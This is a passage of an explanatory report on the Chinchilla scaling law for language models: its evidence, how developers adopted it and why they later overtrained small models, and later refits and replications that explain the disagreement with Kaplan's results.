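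| Chinchilla | 67.6% |
| Human experts | 89.8% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 subjects, equally well in two and worse in four. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another large collection of tests, it averaged 65.1 percent against Gopher's 54.4 and did worse on only four. It also predicted text better on every part of the Pile, a public collection of writing from many sources. The group gave this result less weight because Chinchilla's larger training set was more likely to contain the test passages. Chinchilla also beat Megatron-Turing NLG, which had more than seven times as many parameters, on three of the four common-sense tests for which the group had scores for both models. Because Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, it needed much less memory and computation to run.

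Chinchilla differed from Gopher in more than model size and data. The group switched to AdamW, a newer version of the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, and stored the parameters at higher precision between steps. In small experiments, these changes alone clearly improved results. The group also changed the mix of training text and how it was split into tokens. The compute may also have differed. The 6ND formula gives 5.0 × 10²³ operations for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla, although the group's own figure for Gopher, 5.76 × 10²³, is much closer to Chinchilla's. The better training set-up probably explains some of the improvement on MMLU. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the smaller model also did better in the test at 10²¹ operations, where Hoffmann and colleagues used the same batch size and learning rate for both models.

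The large test also can't show which of the three methods was best. It compared a model near the predicted optimum with one four times larger, and all three methods predicted that the smaller model would win. The group acknowledged having only two comparable runs at that scale and none at intermediate scales. It also warned that its power laws might still overestimate the best model size for large budgets, because of the curve in the data. The test therefore strongly supports the claim that Gopher was too large, but is little evidence for the exact ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

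### What readers could use, and what DeepMind kept

Readers could apply much of the paper as soon as it appeared. The square-root rule needs only the compute budget, and readers could look up model sizes in the tables without calculating anything. They could also check the tables. The one for the parametric fit lists 1.26 × 10²⁴ operations for a 175-billion-parameter model trained on 12 trillion tokens, which is less than it lists for the 67-billion-parameter model in the row above. Multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens shows that the exponent should be 25.

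The exponents are easier to reuse than the ratio. *Thoughts on Chinchilla* explains that the group's claim that size and data should grow equally was meant to hold across datasets, but the starting number of tokens depends on the text and the design of the model. For instance, with a version of DeepMind's data with fewer duplicates, the optimum at Gopher's budget might have been 1 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion, with the same exponents. A careful developer would therefore copy the exponents but measure the ratio again for each new dataset or model design. The essay suggests that three to five small runs at a single budget would give a first estimate.

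Repeating the full equal-compute experiment would cost more. With ten models at each of the nine budgets, it would take about 5 × 10²² operations, or 9 percent of Gopher's compute. According to *Thoughts on Chinchilla*, 64 Nvidia H100 processors running for a week could perform about 1.9 × 10²² operations for $43,000. At those 2023 prices, the experiment would cost roughly $115,000. Most university groups would find that expensive, though it is a small sum for a company about to train a large model.

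The paper explained its three methods clearly enough for people outside DeepMind to teach them. Seven months after publication, Maskara and Park (2022) went through all three in a Princeton lecture that shares the paper's title, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They also derived the 6ND formula and explained how Kaplan's learning rate schedule had affected his results. Carrying out the experiments would have been a harder test of the paper's explanation.

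The paper left out some practical knowledge. Hoffmann and colleagues gave the shape of every network and the range of learning rates, but they said they had chosen the batch sizes by "well-tested heuristics" and did not explain these for the scaling runs. A developer experienced in training models could supply the missing details, but a newcomer would have to experiment, and badly chosen settings could distort the fitted law.

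DeepMind also kept most of the materials private. In a checklist attached to the paper's version for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, Hoffmann and colleagues answered "No" when asked whether they had included the code and data needed to reproduce the main results. They explained that both were proprietary, but said they had given clear instructions for reproducing the scaling method. They also reported no repeated runs of the same model, because of the cost. DeepMind did not release Chinchilla itself, and the paper gives the losses from the 400 training runs only in charts. NeurIPS nevertheless gave the paper an Outstanding Paper award.

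Anyone could use the formula, but people outside DeepMind could not easily refit its five constants to the original data. This mattered most for the parametric fit, in which later replications found errors.

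## How fast developers adopted Chinchilla, and why they then departed from it

In February 2023, eleven months after the Chinchilla paper appeared, Meta released LLaMA, the first prominent family of models from outside Google to follow the paper's advice. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) wrote in *LLaMA* that the Chinchilla scaling laws had inspired their approach to training, but they also explained why they had trained three of their four models on far more text than those laws call for.

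Among the full-size models listed in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Google's LaMDA had the highest ratio before Chinchilla, at about 5 tokens per parameter. The table below shows the ratios of later models. Meta made the Llama models, and the chip company Cerebras made Cerebras-GPT. The figures for the last two models, made by Alibaba and Liquid AI, come from a running list kept by the AI commentator Alan Thompson (2023).

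| Model | Date | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | February 2023 | 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 149 |
| LLaMA 65B | February 2023 | 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21 |
| Cerebras-GPT 13B | April 2023 | 13 billion | 257 billion | 20 |
| Llama 2 7B | July 2023 | 7 billion | 2.0 trillion | 286 |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 70 billion | 2.0 trillion | 29 |
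| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 8 billion | about 15 trillion | 1,875 |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 70 billion | about 15 trillion | 214 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | April 2025 | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 60,000 |
| LFM2.5-350M | April 2026 | 0.35 billion | 28 trillion | 80,000 |

In each Llama generation, the largest model's ratio was within about a factor of two of Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, while the smallest model's was much further from it. The two models at the bottom had record ratios when they came out. Both are tiny, so they show the extreme of recent practice and are weak evidence about the typical large model of 2025 or 2026.

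### Time to read and time to train

The Chinchilla result spread quickly. By June 2022, Thompson had published a table applying its ratio to hypothetical models of up to 500 trillion parameters. Anyone online could have made the same table on the day the paper came out.

Meta took longer because it had to prepare a dataset and develop new models. LLaMA's training data included Wikipedia text from June to August 2022, so the dataset cannot have been complete before that summer. Touvron and colleagues estimated that they used 2,048 Nvidia processors for about five months to develop the models. The four final training runs used 1.77 million processor-hours, equivalent to 36 days on those processors, including about 21 days for the largest model. The remaining time presumably went on experiments, restarts and idle periods.

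If those five months ended just before publication, they began in late September 2022. Reading the paper, deciding to act on it and preparing the data would then have taken at most six months. Much of that time probably went into the data, so understanding the result took only a small part of the eleven months.

Developers with a model already under way could not use Chinchilla's result. Meta's OPT models, also from 2022, still used 300 billion training tokens, the same number as GPT-3. Some developers still used about as many in 2023. The Pythia models, a public family built for research, were all trained on 299.9 billion tokens, though the largest had only 12 billion parameters and so received about 25 tokens per parameter.

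A survey published in 1985 by the economist Edwin Mansfield offers a comparison from before the internet. He collected data from 100 American firms on how soon their rivals learned what they were doing. On average, rivals learned of a decision to develop something within about 12 to 18 months. Details of how a new product or process worked generally leaked within about a year.

The resemblance between LLaMA's eleven months and Mansfield's figure is mostly a coincidence, because the two cover different intervals. Mansfield measured from the time a firm made its decision or had its new process to the time rivals had the information. Rivals had Chinchilla's result on the day it was published, and the eleven months after that include the time needed to build a competing product. DeepMind must also have known the result for some time before publication in March 2022, since it had to train Chinchilla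 and write the paper.

*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, a study of citations to scientific papers in the American economy, found that the most common lag between firms was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Meta cited Chinchilla and had a working product in less than a year. This compares one famous paper with many ordinary ones, so it shows only that Chinchilla's adoption was at the fast end.

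### Copying the numbers or repeating the experiment

The largest LLaMA model looks like a copy of DeepMind's Chinchilla. It has 65 billion parameters to Chinchilla's 70 billion, and both were trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Touvron and colleagues describe no scaling experiments of their own. Developers had earlier reused GPT-3's token count of 300 billion in a similar way, but Meta also had another reason to train on 1.4 trillion tokens, since its whole dataset was about that size.

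LLaMA 65B came close to matching Chinchilla. It beat Chinchilla on all but one of the common-sense tests for which both had scores, but did worse on the MMLU exam, with 63.4 percent against 67.5. Touvron and colleagues attributed the lower MMLU score to having fewer books and academic papers in their data. Their laboratory had used only public text and had no access to DeepMind's code, data or model, which is good evidence that the paper contained the useful part of the result.

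Cerebras went further and tested the ratio. In *Cerebras-GPT*, Dey, Gosal and colleagues (2023) trained seven models from 111 million to 13 billion parameters on the Pile, which DeepMind had used only for testing. They found that roughly 20 tokens per parameter gave the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, as DeepMind had found on its private data. They also fitted a curve to their models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, and it predicted the 13-billion-parameter model's final loss to within 0.5 percent. The paper's last author, Joel Hestness, was the first author of Baidu's 2017 study, so Cerebras had more experience to draw on than most readers of the Chinchilla paper.

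Meta ran its own experiment before training Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by the company's Llama team, describes a close repeat of DeepMind's equal-compute method. The team trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters at compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, the same starting point as DeepMind's, up to 10²². The resulting power law for the best number of training tokens was

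D = 0.29 × C^0.53

The team then extended this line by a factor of 3,800 to its planned budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which gave a model with 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla's rule of thumb would have given about 563 billion parameters and 11.3 trillion tokens. The equal-compute curves flatten around their minimum as compute grows, so the team judged that small changes would do little harm and chose 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens.

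Putting the planned budget into the printed formula gives a different result, about 10.5 trillion tokens. At this scale, raising the exponent by 0.01 multiplies the answer by 1.8. Ordinary rounding of the two constants could account for a figure of at most 14.3 trillion, so perhaps the team truncated them instead. Another developer could follow Meta's method from the text but could not reproduce its main prediction from the published numbers.

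Other developers also remeasured the best ratio. Thompson's list includes an average of 192 tokens per parameter from Tsinghua University's fit for its MiniCPM models, and about 30 from the Chinese company DeepSeek's fit. DeepSeek's researchers found that better data shifts the optimum toward larger models, which would explain some of the disagreement. Google ran scaling tests for PaLM 2, its 2023 successor to PaLM. The engineer Glenn Lockwood, whose notes on scaling laws draw on the PaLM 2 report, observes that every leading model seems to have its own constants. He concludes from Llama 3's constants that developers need to run their own experiments before training a new model.

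### What it costs to run a model

All of these fits, like Chinchilla's, account only for the compute used in training. Touvron and colleagues objected that this leaves out inference, the computation a finished model does each time someone uses it. They argued that between two models that perform equally well, a large service should choose the one that is cheaper to run, even if it cost more to train. Under Chinchilla's rule, a model with 10 billion parameters should be trained on 200 billion tokens, but they found that their 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion.

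Inference needs only the forward pass, so each token takes about 2N operations for a model with N parameters, a third as many as in training. A popular model may process trillions of tokens after deployment.

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turned the argument into a calculation. They fixed the loss that a developer wants to reach and looked for the model that reaches it at the lowest lifetime cost,

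6ND + 2NI

where I is the number of tokens the model will process in service. They kept DeepMind's parametric formula for the loss. Minimizing the cost at a fixed loss gives the condition

αA/N^α = (1 + I/3D) × βB/D^β

When I is zero, this is the Chinchilla condition. If the model will process three times as many tokens in use as in training, the factor in brackets is 2, so the developer should train a smaller model and compensate with more data. The equations have no closed-form solution for N and D, so Sardana and colleagues solved them numerically.

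One of their examples is a developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens once deployed. Training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer would save 1.7 × 10²² operations, or 17 percent of the total. The breakdown below follows from those two figures and the compute formula.

| | 13 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
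|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 0.6 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 47 | 187 |
| Training compute | 4.8 × 10²² | 5.5 × 10²² |
| Compute for 2 trillion tokens in service | 5.2 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²² |
| Total | 10.0 × 10²² | 8.3 × 10²² |

The smaller model takes about 0.7 × 10²² more operations to train but saves 1.2 × 10¹⁰ on every token it processes afterwards, so it uses less compute overall after roughly 600 billion tokens. A developer who overestimates demand wastes only about 15 percent of the training compute, even if hardly anyone uses the model. The savings grow with use. To match the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model while processing 10 trillion tokens in service, Sardana and colleagues recommend 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times as much training data, which cuts total compute by 28 percent.

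The calculation applies DeepMind's formula far outside the range of the original experiments. To test it there, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters and between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss kept falling even at the highest ratio, and they found no sign of the limit suggested by an earlier analyst, who thought a model below about 30 percent of the optimal size could never catch up, however much text its developer used. But the loss fell more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary ratios predicts, so the true savings at extreme ratios are probably smaller than the formula implies.

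Dey and colleagues at Cerebras accidentally tested the same trade-off when they compared their compute-optimal models with the Pythia family. Their 6.7-billion-parameter model and Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model each took about 6 × 10²¹ operations to train.

| | Cerebras-GPT 6.7B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per parameter | 20 | 107 |
| Loss on the Pile | 1.704 | 1.720 |
| Average accuracy on seven tests | 51.2% | 51.3% |

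The Cerebras model had the lower loss, as Chinchilla predicts, but the advantage was under 1 percent and did not show up in the test scores. The Pythia model needs less than half as much computation per token to run. Different teams built the two models, so other choices may have affected the result. Still, a user who did not care how efficiently each model was trained would have chosen Pythia. Dey and colleagues advised future projects to budget for training and inference together.

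### From 20 to 1,875

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) trained every size of Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, which they said gave a good trade-off between performance and cost. They saw no sign that the models had stopped improving. The Llama 3 team then raised the figure to about 15 trillion, or 1,875 tokens per parameter for the smallest model.

That model, with 8 billion parameters, took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations to train, more than Chinchilla itself. A developer following the 20-to-1 rule would have used the same compute to train a model with 77 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens. DeepMind's formula gives a loss of about 1.95 for Meta's model and 1.93 for the larger one. The real gap is probably wider, given what Sardana and colleagues found at high ratios, and the formula's constants come from different data. But the smaller model costs about a tenth as much to run, which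 makes it worth a slightly higher loss for a company that expects heavy use or wants people to run the model on their own machines.

Leading commercial models also seem to have become smaller, although their developers do not publish parameter counts. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024), an article for the research organization Epoch AI, estimated their sizes from speed and price. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4 and $10 for GPT-4o, which also ran much faster than the intermediate GPT-4 Turbo. Using a model of inference costs, Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters, compared with 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, and warned that the estimate could be off by a factor of two. He guessed about 400 billion for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

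Erdil thought the rush of users after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made inference a large part of developers' costs, which encouraged overtraining. The switch from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's had also made models smaller, but only once. He listed other causes that have little to do with scaling laws for pretraining. Developers train small models to imitate large ones (distillation). They also have models write long chains of reasoning before answering and generate artificial training text, both of which cost less with a small model. It is not possible to tell from a model's price and speed which of these causes made it smaller, so smaller models are only indirect evidence that developers were minimizing lifetime cost. Erdil did not expect the shrinking to last, and gave an 80 percent chance that most models of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4.

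The most recent and roughest estimate comes from a 2026 lecture recorded for the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, in which Reiner Pope suggested that leading models may use about 100 times as much training data as Chinchilla's rule calls for. Pope worked on AI chips at Google and now runs the chip company MatX, in which Patel has invested. He called the estimate guesswork because developers don't report their current scaling laws or traffic.

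Pope assumed that total cost is lowest when its parts are about equal. The parts here are pretraining, serving users, and reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from the successful ones. Reinforcement learning adds to the case for a small model, because generating those answers also takes compute. He guessed that a model processes 50 million tokens per second for two months before a new one replaces it, which comes to around 200 trillion tokens. Equal costs imply a similar number of tokens in pretraining, about 100 times the 2 trillion that Chinchilla's rule gives for a model that uses 100 billion parameters on each token. That is 2,000 tokens per parameter, close to the figure for Llama 3 8B. Patel had heard a rumor of 150 trillion training tokens, which is consistent with this estimate but weak evidence for it.

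Several of these assumptions could be wrong by a large factor. Pope first suggested 500 million tokens per second, then reduced it tenfold to allow for several models in a family. The rule of equal costs is only approximate, and in the example from Sardana and colleagues the cheaper model costs twice as much to train as to run. The 20-to-1 baseline is also doubtful for models that use only some of their parameters on each token. A University of Warsaw study from Thompson's list found that the best ratio for such models falls from 44 to 8 as they grow. Pope's estimate makes heavy overtraining plausible for current models, but the factor of 100 has no firm basis.

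### Was the law rejected?

These ratios are consistent with DeepMind's Chinchilla finding, which concerned the lowest loss for a fixed training budget and was not a rule that every model should have 20 tokens per parameter. Meta's work on Llama 3 is the clearest evidence that developers understood the difference. The team used the equal-compute method to choose the size of its largest model, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and would hardly have done so if it thought the method was wrong. In the same report, the team said that it had deliberately trained the smaller models for much longer than is compute-optimal.

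Meta also used the method for purposes that DeepMind had not. The team chose its mix of training text by training several small models on each candidate mix and predicting how a large model trained on the same mix would perform. It forecast exam scores by relating compute to the probability that a model assigns to correct answers, then relating that probability to accuracy. The forecast for one science test spanned four orders of magnitude in compute and was only slightly too low.

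The case for plain reuse is weaker for the small models. The calculation by Sardana and colleagues gives a different number of tokens for each combination of model quality and expected use. But Meta trained all its Llama 2 models on 2 trillion tokens and all its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion, much as DeepMind had trained every size of Gopher on 300 billion. Meta's reports contain no forecast of demand. Meta kept training its small models past the compute-optimal point because of the cost of inference, but it probably stopped where it did because of how much good text it had.

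Some of the disagreement is also about the law itself. Tsinghua and DeepMind estimated the same quantity, but Tsinghua got 192 tokens per parameter and DeepMind got 20, so a new objective cannot explain the difference. The slower improvement at extreme ratios shows that the formula's constants, and perhaps its form, do not hold outside the range where DeepMind measured them. Developers kept DeepMind's experiment and the near-equal exponents, but they measured the ratio again on their own data and often optimized for a different objective.

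The new objective was as easy to copy as the old rule, since Touvron and colleagues explained it in a paragraph. But using it properly requires forecasting how many tokens a model will process once deployed. A company with millions of users can base that forecast on its own usage records, while a newcomer has to guess.

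## Replications of Chinchilla and what its paper left out

Developers who measured their own ratio of tokens to parameters ran new experiments rather than checking DeepMind's. Outsiders could not easily check DeepMind's results, because it had published the losses from its 400 training runs only in charts. In spring 2024, two years after the Chinchilla paper, Besiroglu, Erdil and two colleagues at Epoch AI recovered the results of 245 runs from one of the charts. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), they used these results to repeat the parametric fit, which expresses the loss as a formula in the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D).

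### Reading the losses off a chart

The chart is a scatter plot with one dot for each training run, positioned by the model's size and compute and colored by its loss. DeepMind had saved the plot as vector graphics, a format that stores the exact coordinates and color of every dot. The Epoch researchers matched the coordinates to the axis labels and the colors to the chart's color scale. The scale had 256 shades, so they could recover each loss only to within about 0.01. They excluded five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, which had unusually high losses, and fitted DeepMind's formula to the other 240.

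The table compares the constants. The last two rows come from putting each set into the formulas for the best N and D.

| | Printed in the 2022 paper | Before rounding | Epoch's refit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.0 (125) |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |
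| Best N grows as | C^0.45 | C^0.46 | C^0.51 |
| Best size at Gopher's budget | 32 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion |
| Tokens per parameter at that size | 93 | 59 | 18 |

The optimal model under the refit is almost exactly the one DeepMind built, and the refit agrees with DeepMind's other two methods. Hoffmann and colleagues had noticed that their parametric fit gave a smaller optimal model and attributed this to a slight curve in the data. Most of the disagreement disappears with the new constants, so it came mainly from mistakes in the fit.

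One mistake was rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28. The formula raises the number of tokens to that power, so for a run of 100 billion tokens, this small change increases the predicted loss from limited data by 13 percent, or about 0.04. Besiroglu and colleagues found the unrounded constants in comments that DeepMind had left in the paper's typesetting file, which anyone could download.

The other mistake was in the fitting program, which searches for the constants that give the smallest total error over all the runs. DeepMind's version averaged the errors instead of adding them up. Averaging doesn't change which constants are best, but it makes each improvement in the error several hundred times smaller. The program stops when further improvements look negligible, so it stopped too early. Borgeaud, one of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors, confirmed this on Twitter.

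Rounding caused most of the error in the fit. On the score that Besiroglu and colleagues used, restoring the missing digits closes 87 percent of the gap between the published constants and the best-fitting ones. But most of the error in the recommended model size came from stopping the optimization early, since the unrounded constants still give a model little more than half as large as the one the refit gives.

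The early stop also explains why DeepMind's error bars were far too narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent of N. The Epoch group's range was about 50 times as wide. Because uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, such a narrow range would have required about 2,500 times as much data, or 600,000 training runs. DeepMind had repeated its fit on random samples of the data, which is a sound way to measure uncertainty. But each time the program stopped before the constants had moved far from their starting values, so every sample gave nearly the same answer. With realistic error bars, the data are consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for a run of 10²⁶ operations.

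Some conclusions drawn from the old constants no longer hold with the refit. With the printed values, even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would do slightly worse than Chinchilla. With the refit, a model with about 2.2 trillion parameters could match Chinchilla on that much text, although training it would take nearly seven times as much compute as Chinchilla did. Chinchilla's predicted advantage over Gopher also falls by about half, from 0.056 to 0.026. The refit also affects Sardana and colleagues' calculations of lifetime cost. Their 13-billion-parameter example has 47 tokens per parameter, which matches the unrounded old constants, but the refit gives 20. Their case for training smaller models on more text still holds, but the savings they calculated would change.

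### Why Kaplan's answer was different

In June 2024, two groups published explanations for the disagreement between Kaplan and Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed Kaplan's fixed learning-rate schedule, but had shown only that a badly matched schedule raises the final loss, not that correcting it changes the best model size.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this by copying Kaplan's set-up and correcting it step by step. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two public datasets and analyzed more than 900 runs. Each row of the table includes the corrections from the rows above it, except that the last row uses a constant learning rate.

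| Set-up | Exponent for best N, OpenWebText2 | Exponent for best N, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's | 0.864 | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the last layer | 0.699 | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.603 | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the optimizer, without decay | 0.518 | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

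The exponents in the top row are higher than Kaplan's published 0.73 because that figure includes a correction. Kaplan's runs gave 0.88, and his group got 0.73 by estimating how much compute the runs would have needed with smaller batches.

The last layer of a language model turns its internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues excluded this layer, and the table that encodes the input tokens, from their counts of parameters and compute. Looking up a token in the table takes almost no compute, but the last layer requires a full matrix multiplication. Excluding the last layer lowers the parameter count of Porian's largest model by 8 percent and that of the smallest by 94 percent.

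A simplified calculation shows how this raises the exponent. Porian's largest model is 174 times the size of the smallest. If the best amount of data grows in proportion to model size, compute grows by a factor of 174², or about 30,000, and the best model size grows as C^0.50. If the last layer is not counted, the largest model appears to be 2,500 times the size of the smallest. The amount of data is the same, so compute appears to grow by a factor of 2,500 × 174, or 435,000, and the best model size appears to grow as C^0.60.

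Kaplan's group raised the learning rate over the first 3,000 steps of training, a period called warmup, which took about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. At small budgets, the warmup was about as long as the best training run or longer, so small models needed extra tokens just to get past it. This made the best token count too high at small budgets, so it seemed to grow too slowly as budgets increased. A chart in Kaplan's paper already showed the problem, since the best number of steps was close to 3,000 or below it for many budgets. Porian and colleagues fixed the problem by warming up each model for as many tokens as it had parameters.

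Kaplan's group also used one batch size, about 524,000 tokens, for models of very different sizes. With batches that large, a small model trained on its best number of tokens gets only a few hundred updates, which is probably too few. Porian's group searched for good learning rates and batch sizes on small models and extended the trends to larger ones. They also had to change β₂, which controls how far back the training algorithm averages gradient sizes, because the usual value of 0.95 worked badly with small batches. After this tuning, the best model size their law predicted for Chinchilla's compute was within 15 percent of Chinchilla's actual size, although they had trained no model larger than 901 million parameters.

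Learning-rate decay, which DeepMind gave as the explanation, had little effect on the exponent. Matching the decay to each run lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the closest match to Chinchilla used no decay. Decay lowers the loss substantially but hardly changes which model size is best. DeepMind's explanation is partly right if "schedule" includes the warmup. However, the side experiment that DeepMind offered as evidence varied only the decay, and later researchers took the claim to be about decay.

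### The same runs with two exponents

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) started from Chinchilla's formula and calculated what Kaplan's group would have found if the formula were true.

In networks with a fixed ratio of width to depth, the parameters inside the layers grow with the cube of the width. The parameters for the vocabulary grow only in proportion to the width, and so with the cube root of the rest. This gives

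N_total = N + ωN^(1/3)

where N leaves out the vocabulary, as in Kaplan's paper, and ω is about 47,500 for DeepMind's models. The two parts are equal when N is about 10 million, and in smaller models the vocabulary has most of the parameters.

Pearce and Song put this relation into the loss formula and simulated 20 models from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, which is Kaplan's range. When they left out the vocabulary (embedding) parameters, the best model size grew as C^0.78 with Epoch's constants and as C^0.74 with DeepMind's, both close to Kaplan's 0.73. The relationship is curved at these sizes, not a true power law, so each exponent is only the slope of a straight line fitted to the curve.

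They also trained five tiny models, with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the vocabulary parameters, although the training runs and losses were identical. They then tested the learning-rate schedule by training each model for six different lengths and matching the decay to each length, as DeepMind had done. This raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas DeepMind's explanation predicts that it would fall.

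The two accounts agree that Kaplan's way of counting was a major cause of the gap and that learning rate decay was not. Kaplan's models probably used the same matrix to encode tokens and to score them, so the last layer in Porian's account and the vocabulary parameters in Pearce and Song's are largely the same. Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to counting, while Porian's group found that warmup and tuning also mattered.

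Some of this difference arises because Pearce and Song tried to explain Kaplan's corrected exponent of 0.73, while Porian's group tried to explain the original 0.88. Model size also matters, because leaving out the vocabulary distorts very small models most, and Pearce and Song's simulation included models hundreds of times smaller than any that Porian's group trained. Porian's experiments are better evidence about warmup and batch size, because they used roughly as much compute as Kaplan's, about a thousand times more than Pearce and Song's. But each correction's contribution may depend on the order in which the group made the corrections, so the steps in the table are not exact shares of the total.

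Kaplan's errors were hard to notice partly because they offset one another. Long warmups and large batches raised the losses of small models, while leaving the last layer out of the compute count made their compute look smaller. In Porian's data, the curve of lowest loss against compute was almost the same with all of the errors as with none, although the best model sizes along it were very different. The smooth line in Kaplan's paper was therefore weak evidence that the experiment was sound.

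Porian's results also cast doubt on two explanations for later disagreements. The Tsinghua researchers found an average of 192 tokens per parameter and attributed this to improvements in model design since Chinchilla. Porian's group used most of those improvements and still got results close to DeepMind's. DeepSeek reported an exponent of 0.578 on OpenWebText2 and attributed this to the quality of the text, but Porian's group got 0.518 on the same dataset and suspects that DeepSeek trained on some of the text more than once.

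### Three counts for the same models

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that readers cannot be sure DeepMind counted its own parameters correctly, a question that Kaplan's error raises. The Chinchilla paper has a table with the dimensions and parameter counts of 50 models. When the group calculated the counts from the dimensions with a standard formula, their result differed from the reported count for every model, by 7.4 percent on average and 15.2 percent at most. A modified formula that counts five matrices instead of four in each attention layer (the part of the network that relates tokens to one another) matched 44 of the 50 reported counts.

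The discrepancy barely changed the advice. The group repeated the parametric fit with Epoch's code, using the printed counts, the counts from the standard formula and the counts from the modified one. The best ratio stayed close to 20 tokens per parameter each time.

They then deliberately distorted the counts to test how much error would change the result. Multiplying every count by the same factor doesn't change the exponents, because the constant A absorbs the factor, so the best ratio shifts but stays the same at every compute budget. Random errors mainly widened the uncertainty. Adding a fixed number to every count had a larger effect, because it changes the counts of small models by a larger percentage than those of big ones. As the added number went from about −40 million to +40 million, the fitted α rose from 0.20 to 0.48, and the best ratio varied with compute. Stretching or compressing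 the range of sizes had a similar effect. Kaplan's omission of the vocabulary resembles subtracting a number from every count, which explains why it changed his conclusion while a 15 percent discrepancy did not change DeepMind's.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can still rely on Chinchilla. Their tests support this conclusion for errors in model size. But the tests used the losses that Epoch had recovered, so they could not detect problems in the training runs themselves, such as a poor choice of learning rate.

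### Different constants that fit equally well

Even when a fit is done correctly, other constants may match the data just as well. In *Ambiguous Fits* (October 2026), Mlodozeniec and Frei examined four collections of training runs, including 123 from Chinchilla and 133 from Llama 3. For each collection, they ran DeepMind's parametric method from 3,125 starting points, close to the number DeepMind used. They then looked for other constants that matched the data at least as well but gave the highest or lowest forecast at 300 times the largest compute in the collection. For the Chinchilla runs, that is slightly more than the compute used to train Chinchilla itself.

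Equally good fits gave very different estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss, with the highest between 14 and 146 times the lowest, depending on the collection. One likely reason is that the floor E is hard to measure from small runs. A curve with a low floor and slow improvement can fit the same points as one with a higher floor and faster improvement, and the two separate only at larger scales.

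Some of the spread comes from poor optimization. Mlodozeniec and Frei found that the standard method's fitting error was between 2 and 180 percent above the lowest possible error. They used a slower search that divides the possible constants into boxes, calculates the lowest error any fit inside each box could have, and discards boxes that cannot beat the best fit so far. When the search ends, the best fit it has found is guaranteed to be close to the best possible.

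Even a better search does not remove the ambiguity. In a made-up dataset of ten points with 2 percent noise, the researchers found two fits that were both within 1 percent of the lowest possible error, but the two fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 75. Proving the full range for the four real collections would have taken too much computing, so the factors of 14 to 146 come from an ordinary search, and the true ranges are at least that wide.

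These results concern forecasts of the loss, not the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. To divide a fixed budget between model size and data, a developer needs to know only which combination gives the lowest loss, but deciding whether a much larger run is worth the money requires knowing how low the loss will be. A single published set of constants is unreliable for predicting that.

### What it takes to check a fit

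Many papers on scaling laws give readers less information than DeepMind did. For their survey *(Mis)Fitting*, Li and colleagues recorded what 51 scaling law papers report.

| Information in the paper | Papers out of 51 |
|---|---|
| A fitted scaling law | 45 |
| Description of the training set-up | 40 |
| Definition of the variables | 36 |
| Description of the evaluation | 29 |
| Description of the curve fitting | 28 |
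| Analysis code | 19 |
| Scores or saved models | 17 |

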